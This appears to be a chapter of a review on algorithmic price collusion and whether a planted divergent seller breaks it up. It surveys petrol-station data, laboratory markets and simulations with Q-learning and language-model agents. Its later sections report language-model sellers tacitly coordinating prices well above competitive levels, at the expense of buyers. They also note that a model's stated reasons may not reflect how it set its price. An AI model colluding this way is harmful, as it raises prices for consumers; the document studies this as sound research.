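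More detailed evidence comes from Germany, where Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. In local markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in a summary with the same title that the increase was almost 40 percent compared with markets where no station adopted it. The margin is the part of the price above the station's costs, so the price rose by a much smaller percentage.

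The researchers couldn't observe which stations used the software, so they inferred it from how often a station changed its price each day, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four behaviours changed abruptly within four weeks of each other, and about a fifth of stations met this test. Because stations that adopt software may differ from the rest in other ways, the researchers predicted each station's decision from how widely its brand had adopted the software.

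In markets where every station had adopted algorithmic pricing, stations became more likely to cut their prices immediately in response to a rival's cut, but not more likely to follow a price increase. This looks like the threat of punishment that can keep prices high.

One station without the software therefore seems to have been enough to keep margins from rising. This supports the idea that a divergent agent can prevent coordination, but it doesn't show that one can break existing coordination, because nobody added such a station to a market where the software had already raised margins. The owners of the stations without software were presumably also trying to make a profit, so they differed from the others in how they set prices, not in their goal.

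It is also unclear whether a station using a different program would have kept margins down as well as one using none. It might have if all the other stations in the market bought the same program, since sharing a program may have helped them coordinate. Clark and Ershov recommend that authorities take a census of the software in use, partly to settle this. The size of the effect is uncertain too. In a 2020 draft, Assad and her co-authors estimated that margins rose by 28 percent when both stations in a two-station market adopted. As in the final version, they found no increase when only one did.

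### When one seller reprices faster than the others

In some markets, prices can rise without collusion because some sellers can change their prices more often than others. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, studied five online retailers that sell allergy medicines. Two could change their prices within an hour, one changed them once a day, and two changed them once a week. The fastest retailers responded quickly to slower retailers' price changes and charged less.

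Suppose two sellers have no costs. Each sells 15 units, minus one for every dollar of its own price and plus half a unit for every dollar of the other's price. If both choose their prices at the same time, each charges $10 and earns $100. If one seller raised its price to $10.71 while the other stayed at $10, it would earn slightly less than $100. But if the other seller is fast and always picks its most profitable reply, it will raise its own price to $10.18. The slow seller can anticipate this and earn more than $100 by charging $10.71.

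The table shows how the outcome depends on the fast seller's rule, assuming the slow seller knows the rule and sets its price accordingly.

| How the fast seller responds | Slow seller's price | Fast seller's price | Slow seller's profit | Fast seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It can't respond (both choose at once) | $10.00 | $10.00 | $100 | $100 |
| It picks its most profitable reply | $10.71 | $10.18 | $100 | $104 |
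| It always undercuts by 5 percent | $14.29 | $13.57 | $107 | $116 |
| It always charges $10 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $100 | $100 |

The third row shows that a divergent agent designed to undercut its rival can still lead to high prices. Here, a program that always undercuts its rival by 5 percent brings both prices close to $15, the price a cartel would choose. The slow seller knows that a price cut won't win it an advantage, because the program will always go lower. It does better by charging a high price and letting the program follow. A program that always charges $10 doesn't give the slow seller this incentive.

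The effect of speed alone on prices can be small. In Lee's market, if one seller always picks its most profitable reply and the other three compete with each other, those three charge 1.34, just above the competitive price of 1.33. But Brown and MacKay's simulations of the allergy market suggest that unequal pricing technology raises prices at all the retailers.

In a letter to the UK competition authority, MacKay and Brown warned that a fast algorithm can look competitive because the firm using it charges less than its rivals, even if every firm ends up charging more. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) give the example of a shopper who finds the same pack of allergy tablets for $17, $14 and $13. The shopper buys the $13 pack and may think it is competitively priced, although all three prices could be above the competitive level. A planted agent that is the cheapest seller may likewise not have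 lowered prices, so its effect has to be measured against what the sellers would have charged without it.

The German results seem to conflict with this, since margins there didn't rise when only one of two stations had the software. But the difference in speed was probably smaller, because a petrol station without the software can still change its price during the day, while the slowest retailers had to leave theirs unchanged for a week. An increase as small as those that speed alone produced in these examples would also be hard to detect in petrol margins.

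## Laboratory markets with human sellers

Field researchers can rarely tell whether sellers were coordinating before a newcomer arrived, and they mostly have to guess at the newcomer's motives. In a laboratory, economists can let people collude first or measure a newcomer's motives in advance. The results give limited support to planting a divergent agent. Bidders who had learned to collude started competing when experimenters secretly changed what some of them wanted, but collusion later returned. Newcomers who liked to beat others made markets no more competitive than newcomers who cared only about their own earnings. A program that copied its rivals' price cuts made three-seller markets less competitive.

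### A secret change in what bidders want

Li and Plott (2009), in *Tacit Collusion in Auctions and Conditions for Its Facilitation and Prevention*, set out to produce collusion quickly and reliably and then look for ways to end it. Eight people bid for eight items in simultaneous auctions where prices could only rise. The participants were buyers, so they colluded by keeping prices low. Li and Plott made this easy by giving them symmetrical preferences that everyone knew, so each bidder could see which items to leave to whom.

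A simpler auction shows why symmetry helps bidders coordinate. Suppose Ann and Bob bid for two paintings and may buy both. Ann values the first at $100 and the second at $80, and Bob's values are the reverse. If they compete, each painting sells for about $80 and each buyer gains $20. If each bids only on their own favourite, both paintings sell for almost nothing and each buyer gains almost $100. Because everyone can see the prices rise, if one bids on the other's favourite, the other can retaliate at once by doing the same.

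Once collusion had developed, Li and Plott changed the auction's rules in ways that should have weakened it according to game theory, but it proved very robust. The only remedy that clearly worked was secretly changing some participants' preferences, which set two bidders directly against each other. In the simpler auction, the experimenters might secretly change Bob's values to $150 for the first painting and $20 for the second. Keeping to the arrangement would then earn him less than $20, but outbidding Ann for the first painting would earn him about $50. Ann couldn't deter him by bidding on the second painting, because he would hardly want it any more.

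In the real experiment that Engel and Ockenfels describe, the change affected the values of two items and lasted for two periods. The participants with higher values began bidding for the item they now wanted, some of the others retaliated, and a price war broke out, but after a while the bidders were colluding again.

This account fits the claim that the remedy succeeded, if success means only that it started competition. The incentive to compete was temporary. In the example, once Bob's original values return, both bidders again do best by leaving each other's favourite alone, and they already know how. Prices likewise recovered after the forced cut in Calvano's experiment. A permanent change in preferences might have had a more lasting effect, but a two-period change can't show that.

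The remedy shares two features with Gal's plan to subsidise an existing supplier. Li and Plott changed the incentives of people who were already bidding instead of adding new bidders, and the other bidders didn't know that anything had changed or how long it would last. If they had known it would end after two periods, they might have waited it out without retaliating.

Changing the auction format can also end this kind of collusion, without a divergent bidder. *Collusion Facilitating and Collusion Breaking Power* (2009) reports experiments in which bidders learned to collude in a similar environment and were then moved to an auction where the price falls until somebody accepts it. Prices went from collusive to nearly competitive levels. In such an auction, a bidder who breaks the arrangement gets the item before anyone can respond. Li and Plott's finding that only the secret change worked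 therefore applies only to the remedies they tried.

### What counts as collusion in the laboratory

Most experiments on collusion use ordinary markets in which sellers choose prices or quantities. Engel (2015), in *Tacit Collusion*, combined the results of 140 papers on such markets. He excluded auctions, which have their own literature, and papers that test antitrust interventions instead of collusion itself. His survey therefore leaves out experiments like Li and Plott's.

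Engel's measure of collusion also differs from the collusion index common in AI experiments. His scale starts where supply meets demand, while the index starts at the Nash outcome, where each seller does the best it can in a single round. In a 1963 experiment by Fouraker and Siegel, three sellers would together have sold 60 units at Engel's zero point, 45 at the Nash outcome and 30 as a monopoly. They sold 48.1, which is 40 percent of the way to full collusion on Engel's scale but no collusion when measured from the Nash outcome, because it is more than 45.

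Engel chose his measure because buyers can lose out even when sellers don't coordinate. In an earlier survey, from 2007, he measured the distance from the Nash outcome instead. The Nash outcome is the more natural baseline for testing whether a divergent agent breaks up coordination, because a laboratory market that scores 40 percent on Engel's scale may contain no coordination to disrupt.

An ordinary extra seller can weaken coordination among people, as it can among Calvano's algorithms. *Mergers, Mavericks, and Tacit Collusion* (Darai, Roux and Schneider, 2019) reports that prices rose substantially in earlier experiments when the number of identical sellers fell from four to three or from three to two.

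Human sellers, like language models, are sensitive to how their instructions describe the task. Engel and a co-author found that people cooperate significantly less when told they are competing in a market than when shown the same payoffs without that description.

### Newcomers with measured motives

Engel and Ockenfels first measured participants' motives so they could test whether a newcomer's motives matter. Each participant made 32 choices about dividing money with a stranger. One choice, for example, was between 354 units each and 397 for the participant with 304 for the stranger. People who always took the larger amount for themselves were classified as selfish, those who gave up money to raise the stranger's payoff as generous, and those who gave up money to increase their lead over the stranger as rivalrous. Of the 88 people classified, 49 were generous to some degree, 27 were selfish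 and 12 were rivalrous.

A few days later, participants formed 31 markets of three sellers each. Only two sold in the first ten rounds, while the third watched the price and total sales. The third seller then joined for another ten rounds, which surprised the other two. In nine markets the newcomer was one of the nine most rivalrous participants, in eleven it was a selfish one, and in the other eleven it was one of the most generous. The existing sellers weren't told which type had joined them.

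The sellers had no costs and chose how much to sell, and the price was 100 minus total sales. Two sellers earn the most together by selling 25 units each at a price of 50. If each maximises its own profit in a single round, they reach the Nash outcome, selling 33.3 units each at a price of 33.3. With three sellers, the Nash outcome is 25 units each at a price of 25, although their combined profit is still highest at a price of 50.

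On average, the newcomer's motives made no difference to sales per seller, which were close to the Nash level both before and after entry. Rivalrous and generous newcomers sold slightly less, on average, than the existing sellers in their markets.

A difference appeared only when Engel and Ockenfels took into account how competitive each market had been before entry. Their statistical model predicts that, if the first two sellers had colluded fully, a rivalrous newcomer raises sales by 3.75 units per seller and a selfish newcomer by 3.84, both compared with a generous newcomer. The table converts the model's predictions into prices.

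| Newcomer | Predicted price if the first two sellers had colluded fully | Predicted price if they had been at the Nash outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 45 | 27 |
| Selfish | 33 | 24 |
| Rivalrous | 34 | 32 |

In the collusive case, a selfish or rivalrous newcomer brings the price about two-thirds of the way from 50 to 25, while a generous one brings it only about a fifth of the way. But the rivalrous newcomer lowers the price more than the generous one only if the first two sellers had each sold no more than about 31 units, slightly below the Nash quantity. For the selfish newcomer, the threshold is about 36 units. In markets that were already competitive, the rivalrous newcomer is associated with a higher price.

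These estimates come from a small experiment with only nine rivalrous newcomers, eight of them only mildly rivalrous. A mistake in the laboratory also put three people with negative scores among the existing sellers. The main result depends on an interaction between the newcomer's motives and the market's history, and the average pair of sellers was already competing when the newcomer arrived. The prediction for a fully collusive market is therefore less certain than its precision implies. The experiment is better evidence that motives can matter under some conditions than of how much they matter.

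### Why selfishness was enough

Engel and Ockenfels' model explains how an ordinary profit-seeker could do as much as a rivalrous newcomer. Collusion leaves demand unserved, which a selfish newcomer has reason to serve. Suppose the newcomer expects the existing sellers to cut their sales by a quarter to make room for a third seller, and no further. If they had colluded at 25 units each, they would now sell 18.75 each, the newcomer would earn the most by selling 31.25, and the price would fall to about 31. If they had been selling 33.3 each, the newcomer's best choice would be only 25.

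A rivalrous newcomer should lower the price further. If it values a unit of lead over its rivals as much as a unit of profit, it would sell about 36 units in the collusive case and bring the price down to about 27. This extra effect didn't appear in the data, possibly because the rivalrous participants were only mildly rivalrous.

A designer could write a much stronger preference for beating others into an AI agent's objective. In theory, however, the gain from a rivalrous objective is modest once everyone knows about it and adjusts. With the same preference, the newcomer would sell 33.3 units and the others 22.2 each, so the price would be 22 instead of 25. The existing sellers would sell less because they know the newcomer won't cut back, and the newcomer would therefore earn 741 a round, compared with 625 as an ordinary profit-seeker.

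The result suggests that a divergent agent may not need a special motive, since the newcomer needed only a lack of consideration for the existing sellers. But it would be risky to conclude that any profit-seeking AI agent would work, because the agents in Calvano's and Fish's experiments also sought only profit, yet they coordinated. An agent that stays in the market for thousands of rounds has far more time to learn that cooperation is profitable than a selfish person who plays for ten.

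To see how the existing sellers reacted, Engel and Ockenfels also projected each seller's trend from the first ten rounds, reduced it by a quarter to allow for the third seller, and compared it with actual sales. Existing sellers who faced a rivalrous newcomer sold about 2.4 units less than projected in rounds 11 to 19. When the last round was included, the gap was 1.6 units and no longer statistically significant. The gap was clearly distinguishable from zero only until round 16, so the newcomer's influence faded within a short experiment.

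When a rivalrous newcomer sold a lot, the existing sellers reduced their sales mainly in pairs that had been choosing different amounts beforehand. Pairs that had been choosing similar amounts didn't significantly reduce theirs. Engel and Ockenfels take this as a sign that sellers with an established norm are harder to disrupt. Buyers may still benefit, because the price falls further if the newcomer sells more and the others don't sell less. Sellers who don't cut back may be defending their market shares and accepting a lower price.

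### Whether unequal sellers disrupt collusion on their own

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a regulator could create a maverick by making one seller smaller or giving it different costs, instead of designing a new objective for it.

Mason (2018), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Complications in Colluding when Firms are Asymmetric*, reanalysed a 1992 experiment in which pairs of sellers chose quantities for at least 35 rounds. After that, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. In 19 pairs, neither seller had costs. In the other 25, one seller had no costs and the other paid 0.50 per unit, which made it the smaller seller.

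The equal pairs sold less than the Nash quantity on average, a sign of some cooperation. The unequal pairs stayed significantly closer to the Nash quantity. Under competition, the low-cost seller would have sold 36 units and the high-cost seller 24. Mason estimates that they settled at 33.2 and 24.5 in the long run, so the high-cost seller benefited from the low-cost seller's restraint.

Under the market's demand rule, these quantities raise the price from 1.50 to about 1.60. This benefits only the smaller seller, whose profit rises from 24 to almost 27 a round. The larger seller's profit falls slightly, from 54 to 53.

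Mason attributes this to the difficulty unequal sellers have in agreeing on how to share the sacrifice. In his model, the larger seller needs more than a proportional share to keep cooperating, whereas the smaller seller is likely to want a more equal split. Unequal costs make agreement even harder, because the two would earn the most together if the low-cost seller produced everything, but they had no way to compensate the high-cost seller for shutting down. Mason sees a similar pattern in the oil cartel OPEC. In 1982, Saudi Arabia produced 9 percent less than its quota, while Venezuela exceeded its own by 30 percent and Iran produced twice its quota.

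Other experiments with two sellers found no such resistance from the small one. The sellers behaved collusively whether they split the market equally, 60–40 or 80–20, and the small seller's output wasn't significantly above the collusive level. Game theory can explain that result too. If cheating leads to permanent competition, a small seller in this kind of market should become more willing to collude as its share shrinks, and the large seller less willing.

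The market-share condition for identical products implies the opposite, but it assumes that even the smallest seller can serve the whole market. A small seller that can expand only a little has much less to gain from cheating, so being small doesn't reliably make a seller diverge. Low costs don't either, since the low-cost sellers in Mason's experiment were the accommodating ones. A subsidy that cuts one seller's costs without requiring it to charge less could produce a patient market leader instead of a maverick.

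### Price-cutters as takeover targets

Darai and colleagues studied what happens to mavericks when their rivals can merge with them. Each market started with four identical sellers, who had no costs and posted prices between 0 and 100. The 300 simulated buyers all bought from the cheapest seller. After every ten rounds, sellers could offer to take over one another's firms, up to four times in all. A seller who took over a firm paid nothing upfront but had to share all future profits equally with its previous owner.

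The paper reports 23 markets, although the session sizes it lists would make only 16. Of the 23, 19 had become monopolies by the last ten rounds. The average market price was 23 with four sellers, 11 with three, 44 with two and 99 with one. Darai and colleagues have no explanation for the odd result that prices were lower with three sellers than with four. Sellers made more offers when the market price was low, particularly when some of them had been trying to charge much more.

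The sellers who undercut the others received the most offers. A seller whose posted prices were 10 points below the average could expect about 0.2 more offers in each merger phase. Sellers who had earned more than their competitors were less likely to accept an offer, but having charged less made no significant difference after accounting for profit. Darai and colleagues describe the sellers who undercut as reluctant to accept, which is a broader claim than their analysis supports.

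Refusing to merge can be profitable. Suppose three of the firms have already merged and only the price-cutter remains outside. If it joins, the monopoly earns 30,000 a round and the price-cutter gets a quarter of that, or 7,500. It would earn the same amount by staying outside and selling to all 300 buyers at a price of 25, so it should refuse whenever it expects to keep all the buyers at a higher price. Its refusal keeps the price well below 100, but it has no reason to lower the price close to cost.

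The terms of a takeover also affect how much rivals want to buy out a maverick. Engel and Ockenfels included a third stage in which the existing sellers could negotiate the newcomer's departure. No buyouts occurred, as their theory had predicted. Darai and colleagues suggest this was because one seller would have paid for the buyout while both gained from the higher price. In Darai and colleagues' own experiment, making an offer cost nothing. Under either set of terms, a planted agent's owner would need to rule out a sale, because the agent may become more valuable to its rivals the more it disrupts them.

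Darai and colleagues also ran seven markets in which sellers could exchange messages before each round. With four sellers, the average price was 99, compared with 23 without messages. Price-cutting almost disappeared, although the financial incentives were the same. Many of the apparent mavericks in the markets without messages may therefore have cut prices because they didn't trust or understand the other sellers, rather than because they were determined to compete. An agent that cuts prices out of distrust or misunderstanding would stop as soon as coordination became easier.

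Fruits (2020), in *Inevitable Monopolies and More Maverick Madness*, concedes that the experiment is a useful classroom exercise but objects that researchers can't turn students into mavericks. This criticism applies more to Darai and colleagues, who labelled whoever charged the least a maverick, than to Engel and Ockenfels, who chose newcomers by their measured preferences. It is also weaker for AI agents, because a designer can give a planted agent the same objective that an experiment tested, whereas a firm's managers may behave quite differently from students.

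### When people and programs share a market

Some experimenters have put pricing programs into markets with human sellers. A program that follows a fixed rule among people is a divergent agent, but it can still weaken competition.

*Human-Algorithm Interaction* (Normann and Sternberg, 2021) compared markets of human sellers with markets where one seller let a program make its decisions. The program used tit-for-tat, adapted to several rivals. With a single rival, tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the rival's previous move. When one of three sellers used the program, prices were significantly higher than in markets with only human sellers.

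The reason is easiest to see with two sellers. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) describes a market in which sellers have no costs and charge whole-number prices, and 60 buyers each buy one unit from the cheaper seller if the price is 4 or less. When both sellers charge 4, each earns 120 a round. A person who cuts the price to 3 takes every buyer and earns 180. If the other seller is a tit-for-tat program, it charges 3 in the next round, and from then on each earns 90. The person gains 60 once but loses 30 in every later round, so two rounds of matched prices cancel the gain.

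The person can restore the old price by going back to 4, but earns nothing for one round while the program still charges 3. Human rivals might respond to a price cut erratically, or start a price war that nobody knows how to end. The program always responds the same way, so the person can easily learn that cutting the price doesn't pay and that raising it again does.

However, an earlier version of the research, *Hybrid collusion*, reports that the program made no significant difference in markets with four sellers. It also reports that sellers using the program earned significantly less than their rivals. In the two-seller example, the program sells nothing in the round when the person first cuts the price, because it can respond only afterwards. Its owner would have reason to replace it, even though it raised prices for everyone.

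In Normann and Sternberg's markets, whether participants knew that a program was present had no significant effect on collusion. They could respond to the program's prices without knowing what had set them. Secrecy mattered in Li and Plott's auction, by contrast, because the other bidders expected a participant to want the same things as before. Concealing a planted agent may therefore do little good if its rule is simple enough for others to learn from its behaviour.

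Werner (2025) compared self-taught pricing programs, which had learned to collude in simulations, with people in the same market. In markets with two sellers, prices stayed the same or rose as more sellers used a program. With three sellers, competition weakened if most sellers used a program and the people were inexperienced.

One inexperienced person was not enough to keep a market with two such programs competitive. Results from German petrol stations suggested that one seller without the software could be enough, but the managers there were presumably experienced, so the two findings may not conflict. If experience makes the difference, a planted agent would need good knowledge of the market before entering it. That is a reason not to rely on newcomers simply because they haven't learned the existing arrangement.

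Werner's results also differ from Normann and Sternberg's in how many programs it takes to weaken competition among three sellers. In Normann and Sternberg's experiment, one program was enough, using a rule its designers had written to reward cooperation and punish price cuts. Werner's self-taught programs had to be in the majority. The theory that predicts a single learner among strategic sellers can pull prices down applies to a cartel that already exists, whereas Normann and Sternberg began with people who often competed and added a seller that was good at cooperating. Neither study tested the reverse, in which programs first settle on a high price and a person with a different aim then takes over one of the sellers.

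## Simulated markets where one AI agent has a different objective, data or algorithm

In a simulation, researchers can change one seller's instructions and leave the rest of the market unchanged, which is hard to do with people or firms. So far, one differing agent has usually lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. When researchers made one of two patient language-model sellers short-sighted, the gap between the actual and competitive price roughly halved, but with a newer model the same change left prices above the monopoly level. Few such tests exist because, as Lee points out, research on algorithmic collusion deals almost exclusively with markets where every firm runs the same algorithm.

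### Patient and short-sighted language models

Keppo and colleagues begin with a model in which two sellers charge either a collusive price or the competitive one, and a price cut ends collusion for good. Suppose each earns $30 a round by colluding and $20 by competing, and a seller that undercuts the other earns $40 in that round. Each seller then needs a discount factor of at least 0.5 to keep colluding.

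The model also covers a seller that sometimes misses its rival's price cuts. The rival needs a discount factor of at least 0.67 to keep colluding if the seller notices half of the cuts, and at least 0.91 if it notices one in ten.

Keppo and colleagues used the two-seller market from Calvano's study, where the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Each agent was a copy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open-source reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise discounted profit and gave it its marginal cost, its discount factor and the strategy it had written down in the previous round. They also gave it records of up to 100 past rounds, with both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit, from which it had to infer demand. The discount factor was 0.95 for patient agents and 0 for short-sighted ones.

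Each condition had ten runs. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5 percent of the lowest one for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. Sellers can meet this test at any price level, so convergence alone isn't a sign of collusion. Because runs stopped once prices converged, the experiment also can't show whether a high price would have lasted.

| Sellers | Final price | Rise above 1.47 | Average rounds to converge |
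|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | 1.47 | about 0% | 159 |
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Two patient, one without its rival's prices | 1.58 | 7% | 151 |
| One patient, one frozen Q-learning agent | 1.51 (lowest) | 2% | never |
| One patient, one adaptive Q-learning agent | 1.58 (lowest) | 8% | never |
| Three patient | 2.00 | 36% | 208 |
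| Four patient | 1.63 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient | 1.51 (lowest) | 3% | never |
| One large and one small model, both patient | 1.78 | 21% | 458 |

Where prices never converged, the table gives the lowest price in the last round instead of an average, which makes those conditions look more competitive than they were.

The prompt changed the agents' behaviour, since two short-sighted agents charged the competitive price. Fish and colleagues had found almost no effect when they told their agents that earlier profit is preferable to later profit. An explicit discount factor of 0 is a much stronger instruction, although the two studies also used different models.

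The mixed pair, with one patient agent and one short-sighted agent, is the closest match to deliberately introducing an agent with a different time horizon, and almost half of the price rise remained. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent settled at a price of about 1.65 and the short-sighted one at about 1.60. Their model can't explain prices between the collusive and competitive levels because it allows only those two.

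Price leadership could explain most of the remaining price rise without any punishment. If the short-sighted seller always picks its most profitable reply to the patient seller's price, as a retailer with faster pricing software might, the demand rule gives prices of about 1.64 for the patient seller and 1.54 for its rival. The average, 1.59, is 8 percent above the competitive price of 1.47, and the patient seller earns about 6 percent more than under competition. A seller committed to 1.47 wouldn't raise its price when its rival did, so in a two-seller market it should lower prices more than a short-sighted seller would.

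### A seller that can't see its rival's prices

Withholding the rival's prices from one of two patient agents lowered the price slightly more than a short horizon did. In the run described in detail, the agent without the data chose 1.60 in the second round and stayed there. Its rival tried 1.65, got no response, and eventually settled at 1.55. This fits the model, in which a seller has more reason to undercut if its rival can't detect the lower price.

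But the final price in that run also depended on where the uninformed agent happened to stop, since being unable to see other prices doesn't commit an agent to a low price any more than to a high one. If that agent had stopped at 1.80, its rival's most profitable price would have been about 1.61, and the average price would have been 1.71.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, also found that hiding rivals' prices from both language-model sellers, or replacing the detailed price history with a summary, roughly halved the rise above the competitive price. They then tested two different agents in a market where all buyers choose the cheaper product, each unit costs 0.10 to supply, and the highest allowed price is 0.36. One agent saw the full history, while the other got a summary and chose probabilities for a range of prices. When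 each agent could see the other's prices, the market price averaged almost 0.36. When the second agent couldn't see the first's prices, the market price averaged 0.26.

The missing data again lowered the price, but not to a competitive level. The second agent learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable, mostly charged less than its rival, and earned 71 percent of the joint profit. Each of these unequal pairings was run only once, so the exact figures mean little.

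### A language model against a Q-learning agent

Keppo and colleagues also paired a patient language model with a Q-learning agent that had the same discount factor. They first trained two Q-learning agents against each other until neither had changed its preferred responses for 100,000 rounds. They then moved one into a market with the language model and either froze what it had learned or let it keep learning.

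They attribute the failure to coordinate to the agents' incompatible ways of interpreting prices. The language model holds its price steady to invite cooperation. The Q-learning agent has only a table that estimates how profitable each price is after each pair of previous prices. It looks up the last round's prices and usually picks the price with the highest estimate, so it can't recognise a steady price as an invitation. In one run the language model held its price at 1.59, writing that it wanted to foster cooperation, and later dropped to 1.51 to match its rival.

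This can't be the whole explanation, because Calvano's Q-learning agents coordinated with each other using the same kind of table. The agent here had learned its table against a different partner. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Eschenbaum and co-authors in which collusion between Q-learning agents broke down when they met opponents they hadn't trained with. Those opponents used the same algorithm, so unfamiliarity may matter more than the type of algorithm. If so, the disruption could fade as the agents learn from playing each other.

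A run of 1,000 rounds is too short to find out, since Q-learning agents typically need hundreds of thousands. The price was also higher when the agent kept learning than when it was frozen. If its rate of random experiments restarted from the published formula, the agent would have chosen a random price in about a quarter of all rounds, which could explain the instability without any misread signals.

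The language model's written reasons are weak evidence for either explanation, because a model can write a plausible reason that had no influence on its choice. Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that such text doesn't show how a model reaches its price, and that their experiments don't identify the mechanism. Changing what an agent sees and measuring the effect on its price is more informative. Bichler and colleagues did this by hiding the rival's price. The agents' prices changed, and the share of their notes that discussed the rival's behaviour fell from 98 to 45 percent, but this doesn't prove that the reasoning in the notes set the prices.

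### More sellers and unequal models

The results for three to five agents look more competitive than they are, because Keppo and colleagues compare every price with the competitive price for two sellers. Under the demand rule, the competitive price is only 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. Measured against these prices, the increases are 46, 23 and 15 percent instead of 36, 11 and 3 percent.

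Three patient agents ended at exactly the monopoly price for three sellers, so adding an ordinary language-model seller made this market less competitive. With five agents, even the lowest price in the final round was well above the competitive level, so buyers would still have overpaid. Keppo and colleagues conclude that five agents fail to sustain collusion, which is true by their convergence test. Bichler and colleagues didn't find a steady decline with more sellers either. In their single runs, three identical agents that saw the full history ended at an average of 0.26, and four ended at the 0.36 ceiling.

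A difference in capability between the models had almost no effect on the price. When a 32-billion-parameter model competed with a 14-billion-parameter version, they took more than twice as long to converge as two large models but reached nearly the same price. In the run described in detail, the large model held a fairly steady price and the small one gradually moved towards it. Once the small model settled between 1.80 and 1.85, the large one cut its price to 1.75 to win more customers. A regulator that added a cheaper or weaker model to a market would probably delay coordination without preventing it.

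### The same tests with GPT-5-mini

Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs per condition. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, 57 percent above the competitive price. The average was lower when one agent was short-sighted (2.00, or 36 percent above the competitive price) and when one had no data on its rival's prices (2.09, or 42 percent above). They take this as confirmation that both differences lower prices, but both mixed pairs still charged more than a monopolist would.

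The short-sighted agent may have helped the sellers. Two patient agents had raised prices so far that many buyers stopped buying. If both charge 2.31, each earns only about 7 percent more than under competition, but if both charge 2.00, each earns about 50 percent more, close to the monopoly profit. Moving to the lower price would raise the collusion index from about 0.14 to 0.96, even though buyers would pay less.

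Two short-sighted GPT-5-mini agents charged 1.05, barely above cost. An agent that maximises its current profit shouldn't do this, because at that price it earns about a tenth of the competitive profit. The model seems to have treated a discount factor of 0 as an instruction to undercut. When a short-sighted agent faced a patient rival, the pair ended up charging 2.00. So a designer can't predict how a prompted agent will behave in a mixed market from how it behaves with copies of itself.

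Telling the agents to avoid collusion had a much larger effect than changing one agent's horizon or data. With that instruction, even two patient agents charged only 1.04.

### Training a different objective into one seller

A short-sighted seller still has profit as its goal, but *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) comes closer to testing a different goal. It describes two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, each trained on 400 worked examples of a game in which both players do better if both cooperate, but each is tempted to defect. The "rational" version learned to maximise its own payoff. The "moral" version gave equal weight to its own payoff and to the payoff it would get if the other player acted as it did.

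The two versions then sold in the same kind of two-seller market as Keppo's agents, with the profit-first instructions from Fish and colleagues. Two rational agents charged 1.73 on average, two moral agents 1.64, and a mixed pair 1.67. Replacing one rational agent with a moral one removed only about a fifth of the rise above the competitive price. The moral agent seldom changed its price, which made it easier for the rational agent to keep its price high. Under the instructions that mention undercutting, all three pairings stayed within about 0.04 of the competitive price. Each pairing had only two or three runs, so the differences between pairings could be due to chance.

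The moral agents charged less, which is surprising because a seller that judges each price by what it would earn if its rival charged the same should prefer a high price. This objective also gives no weight to buyers. Under the demand rule, two sellers with this objective would charge about 1.71 even in a single round, compared with 1.47 for two rational sellers. The training changed how the agents priced, but not in the way their objective implies. A regulator would need to test a planted agent in the market itself, because training it on a simpler game doesn't guarantee that it will pursue the intended objective there.

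### Q-learning agents with unequal settings

*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) confirms Calvano's finding that Q-learning agents collude less if they all have a short horizon. The collusion index fell from 0.65 to 0.20 when the shared discount factor fell from 0.95 to 0.1. Results for unequal sellers are less encouraging.

Carissimo and colleagues varied the learning rate, the rate of random experiments and the discount factor of two Q-learning agents, and simulated a million combinations 40 times each. Buyers chose the cheaper seller, and prices were whole numbers from 0 to 6. In every combination on the profit frontier, where neither seller can earn more unless the other earns less, the two agents had different settings. Typically, one agent was far-sighted, learned fast and experimented often, while the other was short-sighted, learned slowly, experimented little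 and earned more.

This appears to contradict Keppo and colleagues, who found that unequal horizons lowered prices. But the agents in these pairs differed in all three settings, and random experiments can raise profits and prices without any coordination. In this market, sellers have no costs, and together they sell 6 units minus one for each dollar of the lower price. In a perfect cartel, both charge $3 and earn $4.50 each. If one seller picks any of the seven prices at random, the other can charge $2 and earn $5.14 on average, more than it would earn in the cartel. Buyers then pay $1.57 on average, compared with $1 if both sellers compete.

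Carissimo and colleagues also looked for settings that each designer would choose independently to maximise its own profit. They found one such pair, in which both agents had the same settings, including a discount factor of only 0.22, and prices were slightly above the competitive level. If real firms tuned their agents this way, there would be little collusion for a planted agent to disrupt. Other algorithms may behave less predictably. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) gave two simple learning agents unequal tendencies to experiment and found few clear patterns in how this difference affected collusion.

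### Sellers that follow a rule

A planted agent that follows a simple rule can do better or worse than one with a different horizon, depending on the rule. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) permanently fixed one trained agent's price just above the competitive level. The other agent responded by cutting its price, but the price was still not fully competitive, and the agent lost most of its customers.

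Rules that react to the rival did much worse in single runs by Bichler and colleagues. One rule raised its price by a step after a sale and cut it by a step after a round without sales. The language model matched its price, both sellers made sales, and their prices rose together to the ceiling by round 21. Another rule always undercut the language model's last price. The language model returned its price to the ceiling every five rounds, then lowered it again with the rule following, and took 84 percent of the joint profit. The market price averaged about 70 percent of the way from cost to the ceiling.

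A more capable learner worked better. It used the rival's price to calculate what it would have earned at every other price, and adjusted its own price accordingly. In its market, the price averaged only 16 percent of the way to the ceiling. Prices also ended close to the competitive level in three-seller markets where one agent saw the full history and the other two saw summaries.

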